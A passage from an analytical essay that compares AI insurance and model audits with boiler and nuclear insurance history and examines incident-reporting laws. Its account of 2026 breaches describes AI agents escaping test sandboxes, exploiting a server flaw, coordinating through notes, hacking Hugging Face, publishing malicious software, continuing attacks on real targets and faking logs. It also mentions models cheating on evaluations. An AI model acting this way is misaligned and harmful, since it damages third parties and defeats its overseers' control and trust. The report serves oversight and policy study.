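Trout also points to the insurers' profits. In 2017, when the NotPetya attack alone caused about $3 billion in insured losses, American cyber insurers' losses came to only 32.4 percent of premiums. This suggests that they priced the risk well overall, helped by policies that excluded or limited many catastrophes, but it doesn't show that they reduced the risk. Cyber insurers also examine a company's security before insuring it, so if their clients suffer few attacks, that could partly be because the insurers chose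 safer companies, as it was with boilers.

Insurers may need governments' help to get information about failures. Laws requiring companies to disclose breaches made bad news harder to hide, and Trout thinks this turned insurers' attention back to preventing harm. Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) predicts that similar rules for AI will widen the range of risks insurers can price. In Britain, public inquiries after 1882 similarly published the causes of boiler explosions.

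### Nuclear insurance

Nuclear power is a better precedent for rare, very large losses. In the 1950s American electricity companies largely refused to build reactors without affordable insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required them to carry insurance, made the reactor's operator the party to sue, and provided government backing for losses too large for insurers. The insurers formed a pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers, which inspects each plant and can add a surcharge to its premium. Trout reports that these surcharges correlate with the government regulator's findings, which suggests that the inspections detect real differences in risk.

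The pool also seems to have judged the overall danger well. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected a serious reactor accident about once in 400 reactor-years. The government's latest estimate at the time was once in 20,000. A 1992 review of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate. Part of this success may have been caution, since insurers tend to charge more when they are unsure.

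They managed this even though their risks pool poorly. In an illustrative pool of 100 reactors, each with a 1-in-400 chance of a major claim per year, the relative spread is about 2, more than six times that of the boilers. The arrangement works partly because the pool has no competitor. It can recover a large loss from many years of future premiums, and an operator can't leave for a more lenient insurer.

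This is a problem for Weil, who relies on competition to make insurers price risk accurately. Trout wants a single specialist insurer, and the nuclear record fits his plan better. He would most like developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. It would resemble the Manchester association, except that its members would pay for one another's accidents.

The nuclear record has limits as evidence. Serious safety incidents at American plants have fallen more than tenfold, and Trout gives insurers much of the credit, but government inspectors were examining the same plants. The insurance pool has assessed the risks well, but it covers only a small part of the possible losses and has hardly raised its maximum cover since 1957, after adjusting for inflation.

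### Updates, shared liability and a government backstop

A developer may change its models several times during a one-year policy. Weil proposes that the policy would cover the developer's whole business, and that major changes would trigger a new assessment. His examples are a new frontier training run, abilities beyond those already tested, and a decision to release a model's weights for anyone to download. Insurers would handle smaller updates through routine monitoring.

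This would work best if the developer needed the insurer's agreement before making the change. An insurer that objects to a model running on the developer's own computers can threaten to withdraw cover unless the developer restricts it. It can't do much about weights that thousands of people have already downloaded.

Weil suggests that when a loss is too large for one insurer to cover, all frontier developers share whatever the responsible company can't pay. Nuclear operators have a similar arrangement, in which an accident at one reactor can lead to a charge on every other reactor.

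Members of a Prussian boiler association had a reason to want their rivals inspected strictly, and shared liability would give AI developers one too. A mutual insurer could send its own inspectors, so that developers would not have to see one another's secrets. Trout thinks existing law would protect the insurer from many antitrust claims, provided it did not arbitrarily refuse to admit a competitor.

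The government could also pay part of the largest losses, as it does for terrorism. The American terrorism programme limits total payments to $100 billion a year, less than 1 percent of the estimated cost of COVID-19, although Congress could choose a higher limit for AI. Such a backstop would compensate victims, but if it were free, developers and insurers would bear less of the risk. Trout suggests that the government charge premiums based on the danger. AI Frontiers proposes catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens.

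None of these arrangements could compensate people for a catastrophe that killed most of them or destroyed the courts. Weil replies that many precautions against ordinary losses also guard against extreme ones. He cites a July 2026 breach involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which safeguards had been weakened and a model's containment failed. An insurer that had to pay for such breaches would want better containment, which would also help against a far more dangerous model.

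An insurer's financial interest overlaps less with public safety when the risk is biological weapons. There would be few minor accidents to warn the insurer that a model could help someone make such a weapon, and a successful attack could cause losses far larger than the insurer had promised to pay. The insurer would therefore have little financial reason to buy the expensive tests that might reveal the danger.

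## Testing a boiler and testing an AI model

However much an insurer spends on tests, it can learn only what those tests measure. A boiler inspector knew what load a boiler carried, could estimate how much more it would bear, and could usually expect it to be in similar condition a few months later. Someone who tests a frontier model can't count on any of this.

### How a yearly visit protected a boiler

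Inspections are frequent enough if a boiler can't wear out between them. Suppose a plate starts t inches thick, with a factor of safety F, and loses w inches a year. Its strength falls in proportion to its thickness, so it will burst after

T = (t/w)(1 − 1/F) years

Marten's leaking plate at Sheffield was an extreme case. If it started at the usual thickness of three-eighths of an inch, it lost a sixth of an inch a year. With an initial safety factor of five, it would have burst after about 1.8 years. An inspector would have found a factor of about 2.8 after a year, or 2.4 after the 14 months that British law allowed from 1901. Prussia's six-year interval between internal examinations was safe only for plates that lost less than a twentieth of an inch a year.

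The formula does not account for cracks, weak seams or safety valves weighted down with bricks, but it gives an owner a reason to choose yearly inspections over inspections every two years. The intervals in AI laws are not based on any such calculation.

| Examination | Interval |
|---|---|
| Manchester association, 1855 | Five visits a year |
| American steamboats, 1852 | One year |
| Prussia, 1872 | Two years outside, six years inside |
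| British factories, 1901 | 14 months |
| Illinois audits of AI developers, from 2028 | One year |
| FRONTIER Act assessments (bill) | Six months |

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep adjusting their models and the software around them. They propose reviewing slow-changing things, such as a company's safety culture, at fixed intervals, adding a review when there is a new release or a serious incident, and using automated monitoring for whatever changes fastest. Yearly audits may therefore be better for assessing a company's management than for assessing its models.

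### Three kinds of AI test

A capability test measures what a model can do when someone asks it to. In a "capture-the-flag" challenge, for example, the model has to break into a computer and find a hidden piece of information. Developers often switch off the filters that block dangerous requests to measure the model's underlying ability. A model that scores low might still succeed with better tools, more time or a clearer prompt. Scores from different years are also hard to compare because the tests change. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company started with a set of 40 such challenges in February 2025 and added other tests as its models improved.

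A score can also be too high. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) quotes METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. One model, told to update a web application, took a screenshot of a fake version instead.

A test of harmful tendencies measures how often a model misbehaves when it has the chance and nobody has told it to. Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (August 2026) that agents running on the two companies' models took unauthorised actions online during a British evaluation. The results of such tests apply only to situations like the ones the testers thought of, and even there, rare failures are easy to miss. If a model behaves well in all of 1,000 trials, a standard rule of thumb (three divided by the number of trials) still allows a failure rate of up to 0.3 percent,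 or 3,000 failures in a million uses.

A review of safeguards tests whether the filters, monitors and access controls around a model prevent harm. Reviewers might send thousands of dangerous requests and count how many get through. Their result holds only while the safeguards are on, and only for the kinds of attack they tried.

None of these results works like a factor of safety, which compares one pressure with another. A model's score of 40 percent on hacking challenges does not show how close it is to being able to shut down a hospital. A filter that stops 99 percent of dangerous requests may be good enough against a casual user, but someone who tries 500 times, with an independent 1 percent chance each time, is almost certain to get through.

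A hydrostatic test also put a boiler under pressure without the danger of steam. In a capability test, by contrast, the developer removes the safeguards and keeps the dangerous ability, so safety depends on isolating the computers that run the test. In 2026 that isolation failed at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

### The breaches of 2026

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had escaped from a test of hacking skills and broken into Hugging Face. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the models could fetch software through an internal server. They used a previously unknown flaw in that server to get onto the internet, then entered Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers to the test.

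Warning signs had appeared two months earlier. In a later technical report, OpenAI describes agents leaving one another notes on the server from 12 May. By 26 May some agents had used a flaw in the server to get online, and an internal team noticed unauthorised internet access around that time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. In early July the agents' activity put the server out of action, and investigators found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it.

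OpenAI made repairs and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The next day agents began escaping again, and they broke into parts of Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face itself detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own test on 20 July, after another alert. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, about 1,200 agents found the notes and 700 joined the attack.

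OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to start searching its own records on 23 July. By the next day it had found six test runs, out of 141,006, in which a Claude model had broken into real systems. The runs affected three organisations, and the earliest dated from April. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach when it published its report had not noticed anything.

Anthropic's models got out through an open internet connection, without needing an unknown flaw. The test machines had this connection because the company and its evaluation partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other about the setup. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access and everything was a simulation.

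The incidents involved three models. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real but continued the attack. Mythos 5 considered whether it was on the real internet, decided it wasn't, and published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. The newest, an internal research model, stopped when it concluded its target was real. Anthropic thinks newer models may be responding better, but warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

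Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. At that rate, a test of 1,000 runs would have only a 4 percent chance of showing the problem. The rate also depended heavily on the details of the challenge. Four of the six runs came from one in which the fictional target happened to share its name with a real website. The stress in a boiler plate rises in proportion to the pressure, but no tester could have predicted these break-ins from a model's average score.

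### Why a good result may not last

Models and their surroundings change quickly. Anthropic's incidents involved three models within about four months. An auditor who visited OpenAI on 7 July would have found the known flaws repaired, but agents got out through another flaw the next day. OpenAI concluded that establishing security guarantees once is not enough, because apparently unrelated changes can combine to open a gap. Boilers could also fail soon after an inspection, as one did at Nottingham in 1866, but owners did not usually replace them with a different design every few months.

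A model's behaviour also depends on its tools and instructions. The notes on OpenAI's server let agents share stolen passwords and methods of attack, so a test of one agent working alone would have missed much of the danger. Anthropic thinks its models probably would not have gone online if the prompt had clearly stated which systems were part of the exercise. A boiler's setting matters too, but an inspector can see the rust it causes.

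A model may act differently when it recognises a test, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

Finally, a model can do harm before its developer releases it. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a law that required tests only before release would not have covered it. California's SB 53 does require large developers to write their own summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use and send them to the state, normally every three months.

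### Inspecting what nobody fully understands

Boiler inspection also began without a complete theory. The Manchester association started work in 1855, before the German engineer August Wöhler published the experiments on railway axles that founded the study of metal fatigue. Fatigue is the growth of cracks under repeated loads. The association's inspectors could still find rust and overloaded safety valves, which caused many explosions.

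Some of the failures in 2026 were just as simple. An auditor doesn't need to know why a model behaves as it does to check whether a test machine connects to the internet. Anthropic says that checking the connections beforehand, or watching the test logs as they came in, would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Once its staff searched the records, they found all three incidents within two days. At OpenAI, many test runs shared a login for the software server, and an auditor could have questioned that too.

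Some safeguards can be measured well, at least against known dangers. Both companies say that the protections on their public products would have blocked or detected the behaviour in these incidents. An outside evaluator could check this by running the recorded activity through those protections, and could count how often the protections stopped harmless work. This would be much like checking that a safety valve lifts at the right pressure. The evaluator would still not know how the protections would perform against a method of attack that nobody had recorded.

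The case for inspecting AI developers does not depend on having a factor of safety. But a certificate should list the auditor's checks and the conditions under which their results hold, because no one can currently measure enough to call a model "safe" in general.

### Which failures developers must report

Anthropic found its breaches because OpenAI had published its own, but California's reporting law had not required OpenAI to report its breaches even to the state. SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

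The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- Harm results from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such deception.

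In August a state official told legislators that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. The wording leaves some doubt, because the test measured hacking, not deception, and METR found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs. Even if the exclusion didn't apply, the incident would have counted only if it also showed a materially greater catastrophic risk, which the developer is the first to judge.

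The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident once they have good reason to believe one has occurred. But its definition of an incident matches California's, so the shorter deadline would not help with a breach that falls outside the definition.

British boiler law had a similar gap until 1882, when the Boiler Explosions Act extended official inquiries to explosions that killed nobody.

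| | Boiler Explosions Act 1882 | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to report | Boiler explosions, even without injuries | Four kinds of critical incident | The same four kinds |
| Deadline | 24 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Official response | Board of Trade could send an engineer | State office reviews the report | State office reviews the report |
| What others learn | Published causes of individual explosions | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | Anonymised yearly summary from 2028 |

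Both states exempt the incident reports from public-records laws. The states' yearly summaries may not help engineers much, because there are so few frontier developers that an official who removes every detail that could identify a company may also have to remove the cause of the failure.

A federal bill could leave the same gap. Two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July and cited the Hugging Face attack as an example of the danger. But according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill requires reports only of events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the attack happened during a test. The bill's draft was dated 13 July, before OpenAI knew what its agents had done.

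OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it. Fortune (2026) quoted an expert who said tougher rules could also hold back OpenAI's competitors.

### What a public register would need

For now, outsiders mostly depend on what companies choose to publish, and nobody knows how many incidents remain undisclosed. Meta disclosed a similar breakout soon after OpenAI did, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Mission Local reported that in September Reuters linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May, in which agents had hijacked a German website.

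The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, already runs a public monitor of AI incidents. But AI wrote the summary in the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), and the monitor can't include failures that nobody has made public. Marten had a similar problem when he relied on newspapers.

California and New York ask for little more. Their forms must cover the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. A useful register would also need technical details, which the two companies' reports show they can supply:

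| Register entry | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Unreleased research model, GPT-5.6 Sol | Opus 4.7, Mythos 5, unreleased research model |
| Activity | Internal hacking test | Hacking test with an outside partner |
| Safeguards missing | Filters against dangerous hacking | Misuse filters and monitoring |
| Route out | Unknown flaws in a software server | Open internet connection |
| Staff first noticed unauthorised internet access | About 26 May | 23 July |
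| Company linked its models to a break-in | 20 July | 24 July |

The register should include near misses. OpenAI's agents got onto the internet weeks before they attacked Hugging Face, and a report in May might have led other developers to check their own test environments. The register should also record how many runs the developer examined. British engineers could count explosions but couldn't work out how often boilers exploded, because they never knew how many boilers there were. With Anthropic's figure of 141,006 runs, readers can calculate at least a rough incident rate. Some technical details would have to stay secret until the makers of the affected software had fixed it.

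Someone other than the developer should establish the cause. OpenAI let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigate only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. According to Mission Local, the two groups also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. These limits left out the warnings in May and the decision in June to let the test continue. OpenAI has acknowledged that some early signs could have led it to act sooner. The Board of Trade's investigators had more freedom, and after the Sydenham explosion they blamed an insurer's inspector.

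### Does AI have a lap seam?

The crack in the Brockton boiler was hidden, but engineers could see the lap seam and remove the danger with a rule against such seams. In AI testing, the closest equivalent to the hidden crack is probably an unknown software flaw. An auditor could hardly have found the flaws in OpenAI's server, since even its maker didn't know about them. But the auditor could have seen that many test runs shared a server with a route to the internet.

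After the attack, OpenAI removed the server from that research environment and at first blocked all outgoing connections. A design rule could require the same for every dangerous capability test, so that containment would not depend on one program having no flaws. But OpenAI says its stricter controls slowed research, and Anthropic points out that internet access can make a test more realistic. The rule also would not guarantee containment. OpenAI's agents also broke out of the inner layers of their test environment, which is why OpenAI recommends several independent barriers.

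A harmful tendency that a model picks up in training is a harder problem. It may appear in only one situation in thousands, and a rule to prevent it would have to identify the kind of training that causes it. OpenAI had trained its research model to be highly persistent and to work with other agents, and thinks persistence can make misaligned behaviour worse. That suspicion is reasonable, but one incident can't separate the effect of persistence from the effects of the rest of the model's training. Boiler engineers knew which seam to ban because they had found cracks in the same place in one burst boiler after another. AI developers have not yet traced enough failures to a particular training method to write a similar rule.
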